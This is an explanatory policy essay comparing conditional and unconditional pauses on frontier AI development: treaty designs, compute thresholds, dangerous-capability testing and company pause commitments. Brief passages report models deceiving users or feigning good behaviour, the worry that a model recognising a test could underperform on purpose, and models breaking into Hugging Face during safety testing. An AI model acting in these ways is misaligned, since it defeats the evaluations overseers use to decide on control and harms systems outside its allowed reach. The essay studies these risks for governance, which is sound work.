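# Conditional and Unconditional Pauses on AI Development: What Each Would Require and Who Supports Them

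## What conditional and unconditional pauses are

A pause on AI development is a rule that requires companies or states to stop building AI systems above some level, either for a time or until something changes. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A conditional pause lets developers continue until a system meets a stated threshold of risk, at which point they must stop. An unconditional (or outright) pause stops development above a set level now, without anyone first having to find that a particular system is dangerous. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed both kinds, for national laws and international treaties, and often use the same words ("pause", "moratorium", "ban") for both.

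Four questions sort the proposals better than those words do:

- What starts the halt? In a conditional pause it is a trigger, meaning a finding or event that obliges developers to stop, such as a test in which a model helps an amateur design a biological weapon. In an unconditional pause it is the day the rule takes effect.
- What has to stop? It could be the training of new models, their release to the public, or both, and the rule needs a line above which it applies.
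- Who decides? Candidates include the company itself, a regulator, or an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced systems).
- What ends the halt? This is the exit condition. It can be a date, evidence of safety, the opening of a regulator's office, or nothing at all.

### Where the burden of proof falls

Conditional and unconditional pauses mostly have the same result when the evidence about a model's danger is clear. Both stop a model that everyone accepts could cause a catastrophe, and an unconditional pause with a sensible exit condition would eventually allow a model that everyone accepts could not. When the evidence is unclear, the two differ in who has the burden of proof. A conditional pause lets development continue unless whoever runs the tests shows that it is dangerous, while an unconditional pause stops development until the developer shows that it is safe.

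*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable. These tests check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, and they "can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out". A model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. A conditional pause that relies on such tests will therefore sometimes start late, so the paper recommends a large safety margin. *Taking control* (2023) goes further. It rejects voluntary "responsible scaling" by companies as insufficient and argues that governments should require developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety.

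An outright pause can also err by blocking a harmless model, since its developer may be unable to prove it harmless. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made this argument to the physicist Max Tegmark in *Superintelligence*, a debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball said that aviation regulators make a manufacturer show that turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards, not prove that its plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that AI companies could give regulators numbers, as aircraft makers do for flight hours between failures. Such a submission is usually called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Tegmark's answer works in principle, but aviation can take its numbers from a long record of flights and failures, while Bengio and colleagues describe rigorous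 risk assessment for frontier AI as an open problem.

The two designs also overlap. Once a conditional pause has been triggered, the developer usually has to show that it can resume safely, so from then on the pause works much like an unconditional one. A trigger can also be set so low that it is met immediately. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, for example, argues that someone writing triggers in 2020 might have listed a model that deceives its users or feigns good behaviour, that models have since done such things or come close, and that companies should therefore pause now.

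### Drawing the line: compute and superintelligence

A developer needs to know whether the rule covers a training run before starting it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that month. A system's power has no unit of measurement, so the Institute proposed the total computation used in training as a proxy in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

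Training computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with decimals. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, and a compute cap is a threshold above which nobody may train. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need to run continuously for about eleven and a half days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

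Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, whereas no one can test a model that does not exist yet. The drawback of a fixed compute cap is that it allows more capable systems every year as training algorithms improve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. If that rate held for three years, a training run of 10^25 FLOP could achieve what had taken about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start (2.5 cubed is 15.6).

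Other proposals aim at superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks. No agreed test or computing budget marks where it begins, and definitions differ widely. The organisers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition of October 2025, mean systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by US Congress members Sanders and Casar of their bill of September 2026, sets a far lower threshold. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system no better than people at most office work could meet that definition, though many researchers would call such a system artificial general intelligence and keep "superintelligence"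 for something well beyond it. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports the bill's definition differently, as systems superior to humans in most domains.

### Four texts on the scale

The table lists the answers to the four questions for the 2023 letter, the "if-then" commitments in the *Science* paper, the Statement and a permanent ban. The permanent ban comes from Sanders and Casar, who pair it with a temporary pause on less extreme systems. That pause has its own row.

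| Text | What starts the halt | What has to stop | Who decides | What ends the halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, 2023 (Future of Life Institute) | Nothing further; it begins at once | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The labs, or governments if the labs do not act | The passing of at least six months |
| If-then commitments (Bengio and colleagues) | A red-line capability in a company's model | Whatever the company has promised to stop | The company, under independent scrutiny | Adequate protections |
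| Statement, 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Nothing further | Development of superintelligence | Unspecified | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Permanent ban, 2026 (Sanders and Casar) | Enactment | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Congress, with a new federal agency to enforce | Only a new law |
| Temporary pause in the same bill | Enactment | Development of advanced AI | The same agency | A working agency with rules and model reviews |

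The letter, the best-known call for an outright pause, sets no conditions for starting the pause but is unclear about when it should end. The signatories wanted the labs to use the six months to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but they did not say that the halt should continue if the protocols were not ready. The Institute conceded in its FAQs that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. The signatories also asked for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a debate later that year among people worried about AI, most people thought that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, a six-month pause might have stopped very little.

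That debate produced several variants. A "surgical" pause would come just before AI becomes dangerous and last about as long as the leading developers' head start, so a two-year lead would allow a pause of slightly less than two years. This is in effect a conditional pause. A "regulatory" pause would start at once and end when an oversight agency is running, like the temporary half of the Sanders and Casar bill. A "total stop" has no planned end, though according to Astral Codex Ten it probably couldn't last more than a few decades.

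If-then commitments, often treated as the model for a conditional pause, require a halt only as a fallback. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not. In its example, the "tripwire" is a model that could coach a malicious user through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can meet both conditions never has to stop, but one that cannot should neither deploy nor store the model, which probably means pausing when early warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire. The Conditional AI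 Safety Treaty, which the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in Time, makes pausing the main obligation and has AI safety institutes decide when it applies.

Bengio and colleagues proposed that companies adopt if-then commitments "to bridge the time until regulations are complete". They wanted the regulations themselves to put the burden of proof on developers, and they wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it "in response to worrying capabilities". The company commitments and the state power to halt both have triggers, but the developers' duty to show safety always applies, so citing the paper only as support for conditional pauses leaves that duty out.

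The strictest pause proposals include a global "Halt" on frontier AI that might last decades, described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, that would stop frontier development immediately. Both differ from the permanent ban in the table because they are meant to gain time until someone can build the technology safely.

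### Is the Statement a ban?

The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for doing so. Descriptions of this one-sentence Statement differ. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban until the technology can be deployed safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* used "moratorium", Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) objected to an outright prohibition, and the You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses "conditional prohibition". The Statement's backers also describe it differently. In the Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call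 for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and Tegmark, the Institute's president, who says that experts "want to ban it".

Much of this comes from two uses of the word "conditional". People who call the Statement conditional are thinking of how the prohibition ends. People who call it outright are thinking of how it begins, which is immediately and without any finding of danger. If "conditional" refers to the start of the halt, as it does in the treaty proposals, then the Statement is an unconditional prohibition with two exit conditions. (Nobody has said how broad the consensus must be, or who would certify it.)

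The remaining disagreement is about what the prohibition would cover. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he signed the statement on the understanding that it does not pause today's AI. He notes that its loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view a reasonable version would barely slow anyone down in that time. Ball disagrees. He expects that by about 2030 a system may have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and may reason about law better than any lawyer, without being dangerous, and he thinks any legal definition of superintelligence would include it. He told Tegmark that, in practice, legislators would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7.

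Ball's deeper objection is to the exit clause. He argues that someone has to build at least large parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, and that under a ban only an officially approved group could do so, which would give that group a monopoly. According to Mowshowitz, Ball would have kept quiet about a statement that simply said "never". Tegmark responded that a law could list the harms society will not accept and require companies to show that their systems will not cause them, without defining superintelligence. Ball observed that this is a licensing regime for frontier AI, and Tegmark agreed.

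Ball seems right that the Statement's wording leaves open the decisive question of which training runs count as attempts at superintelligence. Someone would have to settle that before officials could enforce the Statement, and depending on the answer, enforcement could stop nothing for years or stop the next generation of models. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signatory wants frontier training to halt now.

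### Three levels of political appetite

Saying that a pause "has support" can mean three things. Stated support is what people say they favour in a petition, a speech or an opinion poll. Priority is what they choose when a pause competes with something else they want, such as economic growth or a lead over China. Binding action is an enforceable law, treaty or regulation.

Stating support takes little effort, and people who support the same statement may disagree about what they want. The 2023 letter drew 31,810 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 for the Statement on one of its pages (a copy of the Statement's own page has 71,390). But when the organisers of the 2023 debate looked for someone to defend the letter's six-month pause, they found nobody, although many of the participants had signed the letter. According to Astral Codex Ten, the letter was a compromise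 between different positions, and people had signed it to support one or another of them.

Someone can also sincerely want a pause and still rank it below other things. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. His support is conditional, since he would not have his company stop alone. Astral Codex Ten expects something similar of the public, whose dislike of AI might not last if a rule restricted their own laptops and gaming machines. This is a guess about a rule nobody has tried, but a petition or a yes-or-no poll question could not refute it.

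Even people whose first priority is a pause need a majority, a legal text and, for a treaty, foreign governments willing to sign. Current employees of AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher, have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. If the bill passes, violators could get up to 20 years in prison, but it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

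## How a treaty with a risk trigger would work

In March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, reviewed earlier proposals and combined parts of them into the provisions of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Two of the three work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which had first put the idea forward in *Time*. The provisions are a short list of recommendations, not a legal draft, so negotiators would have to fill many gaps. Whether the treaty could ever stop a model depends on how they fill a few of those gaps.

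### From compute threshold to halt

The process would go roughly like this:

1. AI safety institutes set a compute threshold, revise it, and decide how to count compute. (Researchers disagree on whether to count only the main training run or also later fine-tuning and the computation a model uses to answer questions.)
2. Institutes or other public bodies audit each model above the threshold while the developer is still training it, at intervals that the institutes approve. They run evaluations and "red-team" the model, meaning that they try to make it misbehave. They get more access than an ordinary user. At most, they can inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and fine-tune it.
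3. Accredited private firms audit the developer. They check its security, its risk management and its "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry, where inspectors read a plant's documents and interview its staff to find out how seriously people take safety.
4. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk through loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use.
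5. If it does, the states that have joined must make sure that its development stops.

The treaty would ideally cover both companies and governments, including their military and civilian models. Unlike several other proposals, it has no exemption for an international research institute. Scholefield and colleagues think it could be effective only if both the US and China joined. Governments would check compliance mainly by tracking chips and computing power.

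Under a treaty with a risk trigger, a model that crosses the compute threshold becomes subject to audits, and only a finding about risk triggers a halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also sets a threshold in FLOP, but uses it as a cap on compute, which makes the proposal an unconditional pause for everything above the threshold.

Step 4 is the hardest to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. They then write that states must pause development if institutes "determine" that a model does pose one, which puts the burden on the institutes. If an institute has run all its tests, found nothing decisive and still has doubts, it has neither been convinced that the model is safe nor determined that it is dangerous. Training would probably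 continue, because only a determination of danger triggers a pause.

### What the text leaves open

The provisions give no number for the compute threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues collected the numbers in other proposals. These come from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wrote *Taking control* and a separate draft treaty; Tolga Bilge, who drafted a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation; Robert Trager and others; and the campaign group PauseAI. The last column below shows how long ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take to reach each threshold.

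| Proposal | Training compute | What applies above it | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti and Wasil, draft treaty | 10^21 FLOP | Regulation | 100 seconds |
| Bilge, lower limit | 10^23 FLOP | Only a joint international laboratory may develop | 2.8 hours |
| Trager and others | 10^24 FLOP | Developers need a licence | 28 hours |
| Miotti and Wasil, *Taking control* | 10^24 FLOP | Only an international consortium may develop | 28 hours |
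| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | Development depends on evaluation results | 12 days |
| Bilge, upper limit | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Nobody may develop | 29 days |

The US reporting rule under President Biden started at 10^26 FLOP, which is higher than any of these thresholds and would take 116 days on the same chips. With a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, the institutes would have to audit a great many ordinary models, while a threshold of 10^26 would exempt even a model that took the same cluster three months to train.

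Whatever the compute threshold, someone has to lower it as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who studied compute thresholds, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. If algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, the threshold could become up to 2.5 times too high between yearly reviews, but only about 17% too high between reviews held every two months.

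The treaty also has no rule for institutes that disagree. Scholefield and colleagues describe a network of institutes "with authority to pause development", but they do not say whether a pause would require one institute, a majority, or all of them. The institutes also could not easily check one another's work, because each may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. Each government's institute would then be judging its own country's companies, and everyone else would have to trust its results.

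That is a lot to ask of the US and China. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a later appeal for the conditional treaty, concedes that the existing network of institutes excludes China and argues that China must join. Cooperation among allies is easier but still modest. The British institute, AISI, has tested models with its American counterpart, and in May 2026 it agreed with its Australian counterpart to work on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. Neither arrangement requires one institute to accept another's verdict.

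The choice of voting rule matters more than it might seem. Scholefield and colleagues list seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one: Britain, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Suppose that all seven test a model independently, and that each has a 5% chance of condemning a safe model and an 80% chance of catching a dangerous one. (These rates are invented.)

- If any one institute can trigger a halt, a safe model has a 30% chance of being stopped (1 − 0.95^7).
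- If all seven must agree, they stop a dangerous model only 21% of the time (0.8^7).
- If four of the seven are enough, they stop a dangerous model 97% of the time and a safe one less than 0.1% of the time.

A majority rule does very well in this example because the institutes make mistakes independently. Real institutes would share methods and blind spots, and some would answer to governments that want to protect a leading AI company. A majority rule would therefore help less in practice, perhaps much less.

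*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) includes a rule for scientific disagreement. Experts would produce a reasonable range of risk estimates, and regulators would act on the most conservative ones. This is close to letting any one institute trigger the halt, and it would bring similar false alarms. The paper defends the rule on the grounds that it would give developers a reason to improve the science of measuring risk.

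Finally, it is unclear how much development would have to stop. The provisions refer to the development of "a model", so read literally, a dangerous finding stops only the model it concerns. But Barten (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, summarises the original proposal as one "to pause AI" when its risks become unacceptable, which sounds like a halt for everyone. If only one model stops, a rival with a nearly identical model can carry on, and the same developer might start again under another name. Stopping a whole class of models would mean that one company's result halts companies whose models nobody has tested, and someone would have to define the class. The obvious way to define it is by training compute, but halting everything above the dangerous model's compute would turn the treaty into a compute cap from then on.

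### Pausing by developers, by risk tier or by compute

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a smaller scheme called coordinated pausing. Frontier developers, rather than states, would coordinate their pauses, using dangerous-capability evaluations to decide whether work on a model could continue. A company that pauses alone loses its lead to competitors, and coordination would avoid this. The scheme would also need fewer signatures than a treaty. But governments would not enforce it unless they wrote it into law, and a company that did not join could keep training.

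The Cass-Beggs proposal keeps the states and sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk to global public safety:

- Negligible risk: no common international restrictions.
- Manageable risk: everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence, under common global standards.
- Tolerable risk: only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until safety and control measures bring the risk down.

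The "tolerable" tier is stricter than its name suggests, because it bars companies and individual governments from developing the systems it covers. This is meant to prevent a race in which competitors cut corners on safety. The tier also gives regulators an option between licensing a system and banning it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no such option.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues also separate two decisions that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives to the same institutes. A political council would decide how much risk the world should accept, and a scientific commission would assess how much risk various types of system pose. Because the commission would assess types of system, including proposed ones, a ban could apply to a whole class before anyone had trained a system in it. Separating the decisions seems better, because evaluators can estimate how often a model helps a novice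 make a virus but have no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable.

Bilge's draft sorts models by compute, without a risk assessment. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody may develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper limit is an unconditional pause because it applies however safe a model is, although people often list the draft with conditional treaties because it has tiers. The same is true of the tiers in *Taking control*, where regulators review models above a "danger threshold" and only an international consortium may go beyond a higher "moratorium threshold". The open letter *Urging an international AI treaty* has similar provisions, including compute thresholds that fall over time, a shared safety laboratory modelled on CERN and a commission to monitor compliance.

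Compute tiers are much easier to enforce than risk tiers, but they can treat a harmless model and a dangerous one the same way if both were trained with the same amount of compute. A treaty would have to rely on tests to distinguish between them.

### Can tests trigger a halt?

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) imagines the head of an AI company trying to find out whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. AI models score in the top 1% in the Biology Olympiad, but sceptics say the models are repeating what anyone could look up. AISI therefore set questions that people could not answer with a search engine. The best models did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour per question and access to the internet. But knowing facts about viruses is different from working with them, so the start-up Future House tested whether models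 could work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong. The models did far worse than a PhD-level researcher.

If next year's model passes that test as well, a novice might still not know what to ask it or how to use a pipette. A model that fails any of these tests is probably safe, but passing doesn't clearly show that a model is dangerous. Companies respond by making the tests a little harder each time. Righetti worries that models will soon match experts on every available test, and decision-makers will still find the evidence too weak to justify something as costly as a pause.

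He proposes starting from a test that would convince almost anyone and working backwards. Researchers would give non-experts $50,000 each, access to a simple laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and the other half only the internet. Even if this trial proved impractical, governments and companies should agree in advance on some tests that are hard and realistic enough to justify action.

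Agreeing in advance on what a result would mean is the most useful part of this for a treaty, since otherwise the parties would argue over every finding. The trial itself has problems. Righetti asks whether a success rate of 5% would be alarming enough or whether it should be 50%, but does not answer. Small effects are also expensive to detect. Reliably telling a 5% success rate from a 1% rate would take around 300 people in each group, and the payments alone would be about $30 million. A reader of the essay pointed out that many people already have basic laboratory skills. A model that helped only them might be dangerous and still show little effect in a trial with novices.

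Treaty negotiators would have to agree on a threshold for each risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing danger thresholds are mostly qualitative. Companies and governments use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons, which describe the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. If novices in a trial succeeded 6% of the time with AI and 2% without it, two honest institutes could disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful.

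#### When a model fails the test

Righetti also assumes that a model is probably safe if it doesn't show a dangerous capability when tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies this as one of two premises behind many arguments for a model's safety. The other is that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous capability arrives. A treaty with periodic audits depends on both premises, because a model could acquire a dangerous capability between audits or already have one that the testers fail to detect.

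In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI calls the science of testing "too nascent" to certify that a system is safe. Its testers try better prompts, extra training, software tools and ways around a model's safeguards, but they still have "a long way to go" before they could claim to have found the most that a determined user could get out of it. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, AISI adds that its tests are not "government safety certificates", though they do give governments evidence for deciding whether to intervene. A treaty's trigger would need roughly this kind of evidence, so bad test results could still support a halt.

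Better tools can quickly change a test result. Righetti cites work by Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, in which the score for finding a common type of software flaw rose from 2% to 71% with a newer model and better tools. An audit using only the old setup would have found almost no ability. A model that can recognise a test creates a worse problem, since it could underperform on purpose and make a reassuring result worthless. AISI was already concerned in 2024 that people might manipulate systems to fail particular tests.

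Evidence from 2026 mostly makes the trigger look less reliable. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. A fixed set of tasks that models couldn't complete when negotiators chose it could be easy for them by the time the treaty came into force. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and the soaring cost of computing power are straining evaluators while models become harder to measure.

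Axios also describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, institutes would test a model and reach a finding, and a state would then stop the work. In this case the harm came from the testing. An institute would therefore need to contain a model before knowing whether it was dangerous, but the treaty's security audits apply to developers, not institutes.

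Tests can still be useful triggers, but their limits suggest using weak evidence for less disruptive measures and reserving a halt for strong evidence. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that develops such tests, writes that dangerous-capability evaluations are commonly used to set thresholds for stronger information security. A government can ask a company to guard its model weights better on the basis of a suspicious result, but the company and its lawyers will demand better evidence if the government wants to stop a training run.

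### Making the developer prove safety

Supporters of conditional treaties reply that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, not the institutes. The developer should submit a safety case, and if the case is poor, work on the model should stop. In the nuclear industry, regulators can state the standard as a number. The US goal is to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in ten thousand per year.

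The reply works for the doubtful model from step 4, which an institute cannot show to be either safe or dangerous. If a safety case were mandatory, work on that model would have to stop. But requiring a safety case does not produce better evidence. Scholefield and colleagues report that Marie Buhl and others expect developers at first to argue that a model lacks the dangerous capability, and to support this with evaluations. Mathematical models and formal proofs might come later. So for now a safety case would rely on the same tests that AISI declines to treat as certificates, and the developer would present the results.

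Miotti and Wasil would ideally have developers prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but they accept that nobody can do this in practice and suggest broader risk assessments instead. Cass-Beggs and colleagues go further and ask whether anyone can get the necessary assurance for an unprecedented technology. If nobody can, a strict institute would have to reject every safety case above the compute threshold, and the conditional treaty would work as an unconditional pause until the science improved. A lenient institute would accept the developer's tests, and the burden of proof would shift formally but not in practice.

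The Conditional AI Safety Treaty allows institutes to require safety cases but does not oblige them to. One country's institute could therefore demand a full safety case while another relied on its own tests, which would give companies a reason to train in the second country. If the treaty is meant to address unreliable tests by shifting the burden of proof to companies, the requirement has to be the same in every country.

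### Following one model from registration to halt

Suppose a company wants to train a model called Heron with 10^26 FLOP. It rents the ten thousand chips from the earlier table, so training will take 116 days. The institutes have set the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP and approved four audits of Heron, one after each quarter of the training run.

| Day | Who acts | What happens | Where it could stall |
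| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 0 | The company and its cloud provider | The company registers Heron with the national institute. The provider identifies its customer and reports the computing power used. | The treaty obliges only the provider to report. A company with its own data centre might say nothing. |
| 0 to 29 | Private auditors | They check the company's security and risk management. | The treaty has no stated penalty for a bad result. |
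| 29 | The national institute | Its automated tests find nothing unusual. | The tests may miss a capability. |
| 58 | The national institute | The same tests show a large jump in biology, so it starts deeper tests. | It may lack staff, computing power or access to the weights. |
| 100 to 114 | The network of institutes | They decide whether the risk is unacceptable. | They have no agreed number and no voting rule. |
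| After the finding | The national government | It orders the company to stop. | It may lack the legal power, or the will. |

The dates in the fifth row come from AISI's own account of its testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If they show something worrying, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work. Full red-teaming and studies with human participants can take "several weeks", which the table counts as four. The total is six to eight weeks from day 58. AISI calls these tiers its ideal, so a real institute might be slower. Even if the institutes reached a decision the day testing ended, Heron would be finished between two days and just over two weeks later. Righetti's three-month trial would end about a month after Heron was finished.

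During those weeks the company can keep training, because the treaty does not require it to stop while an audit is under way. By the time the government orders a pause, the company may have nearly finished developing the model. The provisions do not mention release. Scholefield and colleagues presumably did not intend to let a company release a model that the institutes had just found unacceptably dangerous, but a company's lawyers could argue that a finished model is no longer in development.

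One fix would be to pause training at each audit until the institute clears the model to continue. For a model that passes every automated test, the three audits before the end of training would add three to six weeks to a run of about sixteen and a half weeks. A safe Heron would finish 18 to 36% later, and the company would pay for thousands of idle chips during the pauses unless it had other work for them. Faster automated tests would reduce the delay, but AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from those tests alone.

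## What AI companies did when they reached their own thresholds

No treaty with a risk trigger is in force, so the closest test of one is how AI companies behaved after promising to stop at thresholds they had set themselves. In 2026 OpenAI placed a model at the top level of its own scale for the first time. About six months earlier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had withdrawn its promise to pause.

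### The promise made in Seoul

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies initially signed. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among them.

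Each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. If its safeguards could not keep a model below those thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *Science* paper on extreme risks, welcomed the promise to halt.

This is a conditional pause in which the company sets the trigger and also decides whether a model has met it. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, says that a risk counts as intolerable when the company itself deems it so. Two companies could therefore find the same capability in their models, and only one would have to stop. Governments could have solved this by setting common thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to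 deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed in Seoul to develop some, but in the meantime each company set its own.

### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

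The halt could be short, because OpenAI can end it by writing down a standard, though a separate clause requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them. To do so, it would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

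*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted capabilities into levels, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

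In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that risk depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

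- It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

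The working definition of "highly capable" is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

Neither situation seems likely to arise often. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead would be hard to get. A single careless competitor would rule out the second situation. The policy therefore would not require Anthropic to stop in most plausible races.

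Anthropic withdrew the promise even though it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Firstpost, an Indian news site, reports that Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but competitors already existed in 2023, when it made the promise.

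Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. By May 2026 the company had published eight versions of it. By contrast, a state that wanted to change a treaty would need the other parties' agreement or would have to withdraw openly.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and allowed the rest to continue.

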